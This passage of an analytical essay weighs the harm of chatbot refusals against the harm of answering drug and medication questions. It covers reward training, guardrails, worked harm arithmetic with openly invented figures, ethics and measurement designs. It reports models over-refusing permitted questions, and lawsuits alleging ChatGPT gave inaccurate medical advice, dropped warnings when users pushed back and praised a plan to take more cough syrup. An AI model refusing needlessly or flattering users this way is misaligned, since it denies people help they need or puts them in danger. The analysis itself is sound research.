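A model doesn't look up these documents each time it replies. Developers train it by having people or other models score its replies, then adjusting it to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the scoring penalises harmful text heavily and unhelpfulness lightly, the model will learn to refuse whenever an answer might count as harmful.

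The numbers in this example are invented because companies don't publish their real ones. Suppose a user asks how to come off a benzodiazepine, and a grader scores the model's response. A full answer earns 1 point and a partial answer earns half a point, but either loses 10 points if the grader judges it harmful. A refusal always scores zero.

| Reply | Score if acceptable | Score if judged harmful | Chance of being judged harmful | Average score |
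|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a schedule | +1 | −10 | 20% | −1.20 |
| Partial answer with warnings | +0.5 | −10 | 2% | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 0 | n/a | 0% | 0 |

The partial answer scores highest here, but only because the grader rarely marks it down. If the chance of that rose above about 5%, refusing would score better. The full answer would beat refusing only if its chance of being marked down were below about 9%. An overcautious grader that marks down one good answer in ten would therefore train the model to refuse, even if every answer were medically perfect.

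The grader scores only the text of the conversation, so a refusal still scores zero if the refused user stops overnight and has a seizure. Deducting half a point for unhelpful refusals would correct this a little, because the partial answer would then have the higher expected score until its chance of an objection reached nearly 10%. But a very large penalty for refusing would push the model to answer even when it is likely to be wrong.

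This shows how training could produce refusals, but not that it produced the ones people have seen. *IatroBench*, the 60-case test, was too small to show whether safety training causes withholding. Training can also make refusals less likely, because a model trained on user ratings may learn to give in if users rate agreeable replies highly.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models mainly to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. In 2025 it changed to a method that scores the reply instead, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Training rewards the product of two scores, one for how well the reply complies with OpenAI's safety policy and one for how helpful it is. A refusal can earn some credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

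With invented scores for the same benzodiazepine question, the reward might look like this:

| Reply | Safety (0–1) | Helpfulness (0–1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a risky schedule | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Partial answer with warnings | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a useful referral | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores means a reply has to do reasonably well on both, so a bare refusal is no longer a reliable way for the model to score well. A very dangerous answer also scores almost nothing, however helpful it seems.

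Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which they had trained this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. They also ran a controlled experiment that applied the two methods to otherwise similar models. Models trained with the new method were more helpful, and safer on questions with both harmful and legitimate uses. Their unsafe mistakes also tended to be less severe.

These results are encouraging, but the main motivating examples were biology and cybersecurity, where the worry is that a user will hurt other people. The method also depends on its safety policy. If the policy treats any safer-use advice as facilitating drug use, the advice will get a low safety score and the model will learn to leave it out. The helpfulness score is also based only on the text, so it doesn't measure whether a missing warning led to an overdose.

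OpenAI's later safety reports, the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, don't settle how well safe-completion training works for drug questions. They include a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of replies that avoid prohibited content. A bare refusal counts toward this share just as a careful partial answer does. GPT-5.2's low commission harm in the 60-case test is consistent with the model having learned to avoid unsafe text, but the test can't show whether safe-completion training contributed.

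### Filters outside the model

Some companies add a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests or replies and can block them. The guardrail has its own categories for what to block, so users may get a refusal even when the chatbot was trained to give a careful partial answer.

Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's dataset and set of risk categories for training safety filters, has a controlled-substances category that covers helping someone consume them but allows general information about drugs. The distinction is clear for a page on the history of heroin or a request for a dealer's number. Safer-use advice is harder to classify. "GHB and alcohol can stop your breathing" is general information, but "if you take GHB, don't drink" could count as helping someone consume it, even though it gives the same warning in a more usable form.

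Questions about wheel filters are even harder, because explaining how to use one means explaining part of how to inject. A guardrail trained to block help with consumption could easily block that explanation. That might be why two models refused to explain wheel filters in Choo and colleagues' test, but the study doesn't show whether a guardrail was responsible.

Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, has a specialised advice category that covers medical advice and replies that present dangerous activities as safe. Neither Llama Guard nor Aegis 2.0 has a category for leaving out a warning the user needed, so a guardrail with these categories can catch harm caused by what a reply says but not by what it omits.

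### When models don't follow the rules

OpenAI concedes in the October 2025 Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and the lawsuits describe replies far outside its rules. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Winters alleges that GPT-4o sent him several hundred messages of personalised and inaccurate medical advice, including one that called his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" "exactly what's buying your future". The medical rule had been in the Spec for months when he nearly died in July 2025, and it is hard to see how that message complied with it.

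Sam Nelson's parents make a similar allegation about warnings. According to PPC Land, their complaint says ChatGPT quickly reversed its position when he expressed even mild displeasure with its advice. The written rules on imminent harm and illicit behaviour did not allow any user to override them, but if the allegation is right, Nelson could get around them by expressing displeasure.

Anthropic's models can also be more cautious than its rules require. Its constitution favours autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person asking. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly after the constitution, didn't give the alprazolam patient the kind of schedule it gave the psychiatrist. Anthropic could defend this by citing the passage on doctors and doses, or the risk of a seizure if the schedule was too fast. The patient could reply that they were asking for help with a legal medicine, at their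 own risk. The constitution supports both arguments, so it doesn't settle whether Opus made a mistake.

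## How can the harm of refusing be compared with the harm of answering?

A needle exchange could make each injection safer and also lead more people to inject. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), by the public policy researcher Robert MacCoun, allows for both effects by distinguishing three things a policy can reduce: the number of people who do something risky, how much each of them does it, and the damage it does each time.

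MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, combines these in a formula:

total harm = average harm × prevalence × quantity

Prevalence is the number of people who do an activity, and quantity is how much each of them does. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction: Come As You Are*, quotes a working group's older, shorter version of this calculation, in which total harm is total use multiplied by the average harm per unit of use, so reducing either one lowers the total.

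The comparison is difficult because a change in one factor can affect the others. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) describes three ways making something safer can raise prevalence: more people start, fewer stop, and more of those who had stopped start again. Higher prevalence doesn't have to cancel the benefit. The chapter cites a study in which air bags cut road deaths by 14% to 26%, even though deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose, perhaps because drivers who felt safer took less care.

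### The break-even test

A chatbot company can apply the same reasoning to one kind of question at a time. Let *a* be the go-ahead share after a given reply, and let *h* be the average harm to each person who goes ahead. The expected harm per person asking is then *a* × *h*, and answering does less harm than refusing when

a(answer) × h(answer) < a(refusal) × h(refusal)

Here *h* includes MacCoun's quantity, meaning how much of the drug a person uses. If an answer makes someone comfortable enough to take GHB twenty times instead of ten, *h* has to cover the risk from all twenty.

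Suppose 1,000 people ask about mixing two drugs. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Reply | People who go ahead | Risk of serious harm to each | People who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Good answer | 800 | 1% | 8 |

The answer leads 100 more people to take the drugs, but six fewer come to harm. At these risks, even if all 1,000 took them after getting an answer, only ten would come to harm, which is still fewer than if the AI refused. If refusing stopped everyone, it would always be the better choice, since, as *Setting goals for drug policy* puts it, "zero use will generate zero harm".

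But chatbots sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose a badly wrong answer carries a 10% risk of harm for anyone who goes ahead, and that people can't tell it from a good one. If every answer were badly wrong, 80 people would be harmed instead of eight. Each percentage point of badly wrong answers therefore adds an average of 0.72 people harmed, so answering no longer harms fewer people than refusing once about 8.3% of answers are badly wrong, which cancels its advantage of six people.

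That threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | People who come to harm after a refusal | Share of wrong answers at which refusing becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 8.3% |
| Half of those who go ahead after a refusal first find an equally good source | 10.5 | 3.5% |
| Half of them first find a bad source, with a 4% risk | 21 | 18% |
| A badly wrong answer carries a 3% risk | 14 | 37.5% |
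| A badly wrong answer carries a 30% risk | 14 | 2.6% |

A company that refuses because the information is "easily available elsewhere" should therefore check whether that information is any good.

The danger of a wrong answer matters even more. The better models in *HRIPBench*, the drug-question test, disagreed with the reference on about 12% of the yes-or-no safety questions, which is above 8.3%. But most of those mistakes were overcautious and wouldn't carry a 10% risk. On quantities, the models were often wrong more than 40% of the time. Many of those errors were probably too small to hurt anyone, but with a drug like GHB, a few large ones would be enough to make refusing the dose question the better policy.

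### When few people are determined

Now suppose that most of the 1,000 people are only curious, and that 10% go ahead after a refusal and 20% after an answer. The increase of ten percentage points and the risks are the same as before.

| Reply | People who go ahead | Risk of serious harm to each | People who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Good answer | 200 | 1% | 2 |

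Answering and refusing each lead to two people being harmed, even though every answer is accurate. One bad answer would make the expected harm from answering greater than the harm from refusing. If answering led 40% of the people asking to act when they otherwise wouldn't have, four would be harmed, compared with two after a refusal.

So a company needs to know whether its users are more like the people in this example or those in the earlier one, and there is too little evidence on what people do after a refusal to tell. One response is to decide which mistake would be worse. For tobacco, the Institute of Medicine recommended giving more weight to the mistake of accepting a product as safer when it isn't than to rejecting one that is. That makes sense for cigarettes, because a product that attracts teenagers can keep them smoking for decades. The same reasoning applies to some extent to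 GHB, which can cause dependence. It applies much less to a patient who is about to run out of alprazolam, because an answer about withdrawal seizures is unlikely to lead anyone to start taking the drug.

### Mixed groups

Users differ, and averages can mislead when those most likely to go ahead are also in the most danger. This is common with drugs. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, describe how a small group of heavy users accounts for a disproportionate share of the damage. That is why harm from cocaine stayed high in the United States while the number of users fell.

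Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are regular users who will take the drug whether or not the AI answers, and the other 900 are curious. Suppose also that an answer halves the risk for everyone who takes the drug but triples the number of curious people who try it.

| Group | After a refusal | After a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 regular users | 100 go ahead at 10% risk, 10 come to harm | 100 go ahead at 5% risk, 5 come to harm |
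| 900 curious people | 90 go ahead at 1% risk, 0.9 come to harm | 270 go ahead at 0.5% risk, 1.35 come to harm |
| Everyone | 190 go ahead, 10.9 come to harm | 370 go ahead, 6.35 come to harm |

Answering reduces harm by about two fifths, even though the share of people who go ahead rises from 19% to 37%. This is because the answer halves the risk, the regular users were at high risk, and nearly all the extra people are at low risk. A researcher who knew only the totals and the halved risk might conclude that answering makes almost no difference, because the share who go ahead nearly doubles.

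Answering improves safety overall but leaves the curious group worse off. On average, it keeps five more regular users safe and harms about 0.5 more people in the curious group. A chatbot that could tell the groups apart would give them different replies, but it rarely can from a single question. Someone who mentions taking a drug every weekend for years, though, is very likely a regular user.

### What to count as harm

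The comparison so far has counted every harm equally. Suppose that of the 14 people harmed after a refusal, 13 need hospital treatment and one dies, while of the eight harmed after an answer, six need treatment and two die. If a death counts as much as 100 hospital visits, the harm is equivalent to 113 visits after a refusal and 206 after an answer, so answering does nearly twice the damage even though it hurts fewer people. This could happen if a chatbot's advice prevented many hospital visits but occasionally included a lethal dose.

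The examples also assume that people who don't go ahead come to no harm. That is reasonable for someone who decides not to try GHB, but not for someone with an untreated infection. Suppose the question is about leftover antibiotics, and 3% of the people who do nothing come to serious harm. If the same shares of people go ahead as in the original example, with the same risks, 23 people come to harm after a refusal (14 who treated themselves and nine who didn't) and 14 after an answer (eight who treated themselves and six who didn't). Answering now means nine fewer people are harmed, compared with six fewer in the original example.

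Benefits are harder to include. Many people who stopped psychiatric medicines were glad they had, but the formula counts their decision only as a source of risk. *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (Kleinig, 2008) argues that choosing and weighing harms always involves moral judgement, even when the result looks like neutral arithmetic. Kleinig's example is an Australian report that justified needle programmes by comparing the cost of needles with the cost of treating HIV and hepatitis C. The sums favoured the programmes, but they mainly measured savings to taxpayers and gave little reason to fund other help for the people injecting.

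### Adding a partial answer

A partial answer can be compared in the same way, using the share of people who go ahead after receiving it and the risk they face. If 750 of the original 1,000 people go ahead after a reply that gives warnings but no dose, and their risk is 1.3%, about 10 would come to harm. That compares with 14 after a refusal and 8 after a full answer that is always right.

If the warnings are almost never badly wrong, the full answer is the best of the three options only while fewer than about 2.4% of full answers are badly wrong. Above that, the partial answer is best. With these numbers, refusing is never best, though it beats the full answer once more than 8.3% of full answers are badly wrong.

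This depends on warnings being both useful and easy to get right. Some are, such as the warning not to mix GHB with alcohol. But someone tapering off a benzodiazepine also needs to know how fast to reduce the dose, so leaving out the schedule would do more harm in that case, and the 1.3% would be too optimistic.

### Harm to one person and harm on average

Two policies can have the same average result but treat individuals very differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half the patients who get no treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but most doctors would prefer the first, which never kills anybody.

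To express this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to each person with what would have happened under a default action, which here is no treatment. If the person would have been better off under the default, the difference is harm. If they would have been worse off, it is benefit. In symbols, the harm to a person is the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is how well things go for that person. The maximum prevents one person's benefit from cancelling another's harm. Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit gives the average gain over the default:

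| Drug | Survive, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have survived untreated | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures 60%, otherwise no effect | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Cures 80%, kills 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. In the original example, refusing leads to 14 people coming to harm and answering to eight. If refusal is the default, those totals are compatible with at least two accounts of what the answers do:

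| What the answers do | People the answers save | People the answers harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ever protect people who would have gone ahead anyway | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Protect some of them and endanger others | 14 | 8 | 6 |

In the top row, the same seven of the 700 determined users come to harm under either policy, and the only person harmed by answering is one of the 100 extra people who went ahead. In the bottom row, answering spares all 14 determined users who would come to harm under refusal, but it harms seven other determined users and the one extra person.

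Someone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them can give harm more weight, which Richens and colleagues call harm aversion. If each person harmed counts double, the answers in the top row are still worth giving (7 − 2 = 5), but those in the bottom row are not (14 − 16 = −2).

We can't tell from outcome data alone which row is right, but it helps to know how the advice works. A warning not to drink on GHB is probably like the top row, since it is hard to see how following it could hurt someone who was going to take GHB anyway. Dosing advice is more like the bottom row, because a figure that stops one person from taking too much could be far too much for someone else.

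Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They found that a dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. A partial answer might similarly avoid most of the harm that answers cause while giving up little of the average benefit, although nobody has done that calculation for chatbots.

### Compared with what?

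The results depend on which response is treated as the default. If the default is refusal, an accurate answer can harm only people who would not otherwise have gone ahead. If the default is the advice a competent pharmacist would give, refusing harms the seven determined users in the top row whom the answers would have saved. Richens and colleagues let the default vary, suggesting a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor.

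A company could also compare the outcome of a reply with what would have happened if the person had never asked, as in the earlier table of three kinds of user. By that standard, an accurate answer harms only people who had no plan to act until they read it. This seems the fairest default for assigning blame, but the company would have to know what people intended before they asked.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In simple cases, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and the alternative would have left them better off. A bare refusal could then count as harmful without anyone deciding that answering is the default action. But someone still has to set the default level, which amounts to deciding how much safety a user can expect from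 a chatbot. Richens and colleagues object that the definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

### Is causing harm worse than allowing it?

Some people would reject the break-even test even with perfect numbers, because many moral traditions treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, as American tort law usually does. Eight people come to harm after reading something a chatbot wrote, whereas the chatbot only failed to help the 14 who come to harm after a refusal.

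Ritov and Baron (1990) measured this preference in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*. They found that people hesitate to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine can kill, even when the disease is much more likely to. In one version, flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000. They were more reluctant when told that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether their child was in the group. A chatbot company is in a similar position, because it knows that an answer will tempt some users but can't tell which ones.

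Psychologists call this preference for harmful omissions over less harmful acts "omission bias". The word "bias" implies that the preference is a mistake. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) disputes the evidence that people have such a bias. But even if most people do have this preference, that doesn't show whether they are right to.

In the vaccine case the preference is hard to defend because the same child bears both risks. A parent who accepts a higher chance of the child's death to avoid causing it is protecting their own conscience by putting the child in more danger. A determined drug user also bears both risks, 2% after a refusal and 1% after an answer. That person would choose the answer, so it would be odd to refuse it for their sake.

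The distinction between causing and allowing harm is more convincing for someone who would never have taken the drug without the answer. That person faced no risk until the chatbot replied, and the people who benefit are strangers. So it seems reasonable to give extra weight to harm among people the answer tempts, but none to the mere fact that a chatbot wrote something. In the original example, seven determined users and one tempted user come to harm after an answer. Even if the tempted user counts five times, the total is 12, still below the 14 harmed after a refusal. In the example with few determined users, one person of each kind comes to harm after an answer, and counting the tempted user just twice makes refusing better.

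A refusal can be deliberate and still allow harm rather than cause it. A company might also reply that its model's refusals are hardly passive, since it spent money training the model to refuse. But a lifeguard who plans to stay in the chair has still let a swimmer drown rather than drowned them. The planning matters because a lifeguard has a duty to swimmers, and the main disagreement is over whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to its users.

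### Complicity

Another objection is that helping someone do wrong makes the helper partly responsible, whatever the consequences. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2019) published an argument of this kind against supervised injection sites, where nurses watch people inject drugs they have brought. The argument is that the case for the sites rests on a flawed view that only consequences matter, and that the sites encourage illicit cooperation in immoral acts. Evidence that the sites save lives would not answer the objection about cooperation.

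*An ethical defense of safer supply* sets out three ways of being complicit, taken from the philosopher Gregory Mellema:

| Form of complicity | What the helper does | How a chatbot might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Supplies a key ingredient of the harm | Gives a dose that turns out to be lethal |
| Facilitating | Makes the harm more likely | Makes a drug sound safe enough to try |
| Condoning | Endorses what the person does | Praises a plan to take more next time |

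A warning about mixing GHB and alcohol does none of these to a regular user. It supplies nothing needed for an overdose and makes one less likely. If the warning leads an occasional reader to try GHB, it has facilitated harm to that reader, but the break-even test already includes that harm. ChatGPT's praise of Sam Nelson for planning to take more cough syrup is a clear case of condoning.

The analysis also weakens the common excuse that the user could have found the answer elsewhere. Someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one next door. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that states a lethal dose has contributed to the resulting death even if a forum would have given the same figure. Other sources lower the counterfactual harm of a bad answer, but the company is still responsible for it.

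People who think drug use is wrong in itself object to it regardless of the harm it causes. MacCoun suggests three questions to identify people who hold this view. Would you still oppose needle exchanges if they reduced total harm? Would you oppose them if they also didn't increase drug use? Would you oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless? If people answer yes to all three, their objection doesn't depend on risk, so no measurement of harm will change their minds.

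MacCoun's surveys suggest that moral reactions strongly affect whether people support harm reduction. A 2004 survey interviewed about 1,000 Californians, each about one behaviour. Of those asked about skateboarding, 86% favoured making it safer, but only 50% of those asked about heroin favoured providing clean needles. In another survey a year later, people who found a behaviour immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer. Whether they thought it was nobody else's business made no clear difference. They tended to like advice more than equipment, which is mildly encouraging for harm reduction through chatbots, since chatbots give advice. Liberals can react the same way as conservatives. Berkeley policy students, most of them liberal, supported needle exchanges but opposed a less harmful version of female genital cutting.

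An opinion can be accompanied by disgust and still be right, and most people would probably agree with the students. But the complicity objection applies to only some of the questions people ask chatbots. Few people think it immoral to stop an antidepressant or treat an infection, so any objection to answering those questions has to be about harm. MacCoun and Martin also think few people object to drugs on purely moral grounds, because most who call drug use immoral also cite its consequences.

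### "They will do it anyway"

The usual defence of answering is that the person will go ahead regardless. The philosopher James Forrester's puzzle about "gentle murder" shows why this kind of advice can seem incoherent. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) lays out the steps, which run roughly like this:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to do it gently.
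3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. Therefore, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Anyone who murders gently murders.
6. Therefore, Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts line 1.

The last step uses a standard rule of the logic of obligation, that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. Robinson (1986), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, calls lines 1 and 2 "apparently innocuous", and philosophers have argued for decades about where the argument goes wrong.

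A natural solution is to read line 2 as a ranking, in which a gentle murder is better than a cruel one and no murder is better than either. On this reading, "if you take GHB, don't drink" doesn't imply that anyone should take GHB, so a chatbot can give that advice and discourage GHB in the same reply. Critics who say harm reduction "sends the wrong message" have a stronger case if they mean that readers will hear approval whether or not the words imply it. Researchers could test that claim, which is about the go-ahead share.

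The puzzle also shows that "they will do it anyway" is a weak justification by itself. A chatbot should refuse to tell Smith the gentlest way to murder Jones, even if Smith is almost certain to go ahead, because a refusal might still stop him and Jones has not agreed to be harmed. The defence is much stronger when the person asking bears the risk. It is weaker when that person plans to drive after taking a drug or to give it to a friend.

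Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people should plan around their own failings. In a case that Jackson and Pargetter made famous in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that the professor accepts and writes the review. The worst is that the professor accepts and never writes it, which is what would happen if the professor accepted. Declining is in between, because someone else would write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the two main answers. Actualists think the professor should decline, because the professor wouldn't write the review after accepting. Possibilists think the professor should accept, because the professor could accept and write it.

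A possibilist can agree that a company should take its users' likely behaviour as a fact, just as a road engineer expects some drivers to speed. Possibilism concerns what people owe given their own free choices, and the user's choices are not the company's to make. Refusing and recommending a doctor whom the user could see but won't is therefore not an application of possibilism, though it can look like one.

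The debate is more useful for judging the company's own failings. Suppose a company could build a chatbot that gives reliable tapering advice, but its current one makes dangerous mistakes and becomes less reliable in long conversations. A possibilist might say the company should offer the advice because it could do so well. Jackson and Pargetter, as quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), would judge options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them", so they would tell the company not to offer the advice yet.

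One objection is that this lets the company off too easily, since it can use its own carelessness as an excuse for refusing. Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), reply that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and write. These obligations don't conflict in the way they seem to, because if the professor did say yes and write, the reason for saying no would disappear. Likewise, a company can be right to have its current model withhold tapering schedules and still be at fault for not building a better one.

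Some defences of answering apply even when a refusal would stop the person from going ahead. Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, distinguishes harm reduction based on the failure of bans from harm reduction based on reasonable disagreement about the behaviour itself. The break-even test fits the argument about bans, and every person whom a refusal stops counts as a success under it. But a patient who has weighed the side effects of an antidepressant and wants to stop taking it may disagree with the doctor, and may be right. A refusal that keeps that patient on the drug prevents some risk by overriding a decision that was the patient's to make.

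King (2020) argues in *Harm Reduction* that harm-reduction programmes did not grow out of calculations of net harm and probably can't run on them in practice. Staff at a needle exchange don't work out whether serving each client will raise or lower total harm. A chatbot company has more reason to estimate net harm, because one decision about training affects millions of conversations, including those with people who had no plans to take drugs.

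## How could the harm of refusals be measured?

The break-even test depends on how many people go ahead after each kind of reply and how many of them come to harm. Published safety tests mostly grade the text of replies, so they can't supply either number. A chatbot that never answered would get a perfect score on some of them.

### Tests that silence would pass

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a well-known test of this kind. Researchers at the Center, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds, including a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drugs. They also sent 60 prompts directly to the underlying model, 20 times each, and read all 1,200 replies. They labelled 198 of the 400 replies about alcohol and drugs harmful, meaning that the reply "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". They recorded warnings separately,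 so a reply with a warning could still count as harmful.

The 20 drug prompts include no questions about how to use a drug more safely. Typical questions are which stimulants work fastest or how to hide being drunk at school. But one of the Center's published examples of a harmful reply, about mixing MDMA (ecstasy) with alcohol, contains a lot of safer-use advice. It gives the boy doses but also advises him to drink little, stay with trusted friends, never drive, and avoid the mixture if he has heart trouble.

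Objecting to doses is easy to defend when the user is 13, but the prompts in the larger test did not come with the boy's profile, and most of the drug prompts gave no hint of the user's age. An adult who had taken MDMA for years could have sent many of them. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, quote the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed: "A real friend, in my experience, is someone that does say 'no'". That may be good advice about 13-year-olds, but it is a poor rule for grading replies to users of all ages.

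*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reused some of the Center's prompts to compare other models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. GPT-4o graded the replies. Its instructions, which appear in the later version of the paper, define a reply as harmful if it gives "information that could enable" illegal substance abuse or presents such abuse "in a positive or normalizing way".

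This test, like a strict guardrail, would clearly reject instructions for a wheel filter, and perhaps even a warning not to drink while on GHB. The second part of the definition could also apply to the calm, unshocked tone that harm-reduction workers use deliberately.

The same study reports how often each model directly answered four harmless questions about suicide statistics and policy, such as which American state has the highest rate. Putting the two results side by side suggests that the harm score partly measures willingness to answer anything:

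| Model | Drug replies graded harmful | Harmless questions answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 36% |
| Ash | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 53% |
| Kimi K2 | 25% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 100% |

A model with good judgement would score low in the first column and high in the second, and none of the seven models did. The sample is small, three of the models come from one family, and the two columns cover different topics. But a model that returned blank text would score better than all of them in the first column. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Ash's maker, acknowledge that Ash's indirect replies could reflect sensible caution or "indiscriminate avoidance".

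The Center has used its approach to criticise safe completion. In a follow-up with 120 prompts, it judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises the Center's claim that safe completion prevents unsafe outputs less well than the older refusals did. The gap of 11 replies could be due to chance. The grading also favours refusal, because the Center dismissed warnings placed beside risky content as a "token gesture", according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Still, some of GPT-5's replies were clearly harmful. For example, it gave tips on hiding an eating disorder, which Futurism reports GPT-4o had refused to do.

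Researchers could test in an afternoon whether a grader can measure the harm of refusing. They would have it score a leaflet from a harm-reduction service, a bare refusal and a reckless answer as replies to the same question. If the leaflet scores no better than the reckless answer, the grader fails the test.

### Six ways to do better

These designs run roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence about what happens to people:

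| Design | Comparison | Outcome | Main bias | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists graded by clinicians | Replies from different models, or to different users | Share of needed actions in the reply | Someone has to decide what was needed | Publishing full replies may spread dangerous doses |
| Simulated users | Conversations that begin with a refusal or an answer | What the simulated user has learned by the end | The researchers invent the user's persistence | Transcripts can teach people to get round safeguards |
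| Chat logs | Real users who got different replies to similar questions | What they type next | Models refuse riskier questions more often | Users did not expect researchers to read their chats |
| Surveys of poison-centre callers and drug-service clients | People who were refused and people who got answers | Remembered behaviour and injuries | Misses people who died or never sought help | Respondents may be ill, or may be admitting a crime |
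| Before-and-after studies | Periods on either side of a change in policy | Poisonings and emergency visits | Other things change at the same time | Users cannot opt out of the change |
| Randomised trials | Groups given different replies by chance | Behaviour and, in a very large trial, injury | Volunteers are unusual, and some drop out | Nobody may withhold a warning known to save lives |

### Grading text and simulating users

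*IatroBench*, the 60-case test, scored omission and commission separately, although its graders disagreed badly about omission. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) instead rated replies on a single scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems wrote separate criteria for each kind of crisis, including what would make a reply insufficient. Of the 2,044 test messages, 77 concerned substance abuse or withdrawal.

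Two experts scored a sample of replies within one point of each other 95% of the time, and the LLM judge came within one point of them 84% of the time. This is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a 1 and a 2 count as agreement. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the five models under test. The most important difference here is between a model that is always bland and one that alternates between excellent and dangerous, but both could average 3 on a single scale.

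Graders of single replies also can't see what happens when a user rewords the question, but simulated users can help with that. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 conversations in which one model played a user, ten others replied, and another judged the results. The researchers score showing good behaviour and avoiding bad behaviour separately, so a silent model would get a perfect score for avoiding bad behaviour but a terrible one for showing good behaviour. On physical health, models showed 73% of the good behaviours but avoided only 35% of the bad ones.

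One of those bad behaviours was recommending medication without a clinician's oversight. Discouraging that is reasonable in general, but it also lowers the score of a reply that recommends medication to someone who has no clinician. ImpactBench's simulated users are also unusually persistent, since each has a hidden adversarial goal, and experts judged that 71% of sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Sam Nelson closed the tab within seconds of being refused in 2023. A simulated user designed to persist would have kept asking until it got an answer, which would make the refusal look harmless.

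A better simulation would vary how easily users give up and record which warnings they saw before stopping. It still couldn't estimate what share of people would go ahead anyway. As MIT Media Lab acknowledges, its scores "are not direct measures of downstream effects on users".

### What chat logs can and can't show

Logs show whether real people reword the question after a refusal, mention another source, or come back the next day to report symptoms. Comparing harm among refused users with harm among users who got answers is misleading, because if a model refuses the most dangerous questions, refused users will come to more harm even if the refusals have no effect.

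A chatbot can refuse one user's question and then answer it when another user asks in nearly the same words. A company with millions of conversations could find groups of near-identical questions and compare the users who were refused with those who got answers. Chance would largely determine who was refused, so the comparison would resemble a randomised trial, without the company having to change how its chatbot responds.

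Stamatis and colleagues show how an audit of real conversations can work. They sampled 20,000 Ash conversations and had an LLM judge look for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety filter missed. In the later version, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdict, and found no case in which someone at risk had gone without crisis information.

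If none are found in 600 conversations, there could still be up to about 100 in 20,000. By a standard rule, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number checked, which is 0.5% here. The audit would need new instructions and new clinical checks to cover drugs.

The audit measured whether crisis information appeared on the screen, not whether anyone used it. Logs in general have this weakness, because they don't show whether a user who stopped replying had died, felt reassured, got bored or fallen asleep.

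### Asking people who came to harm

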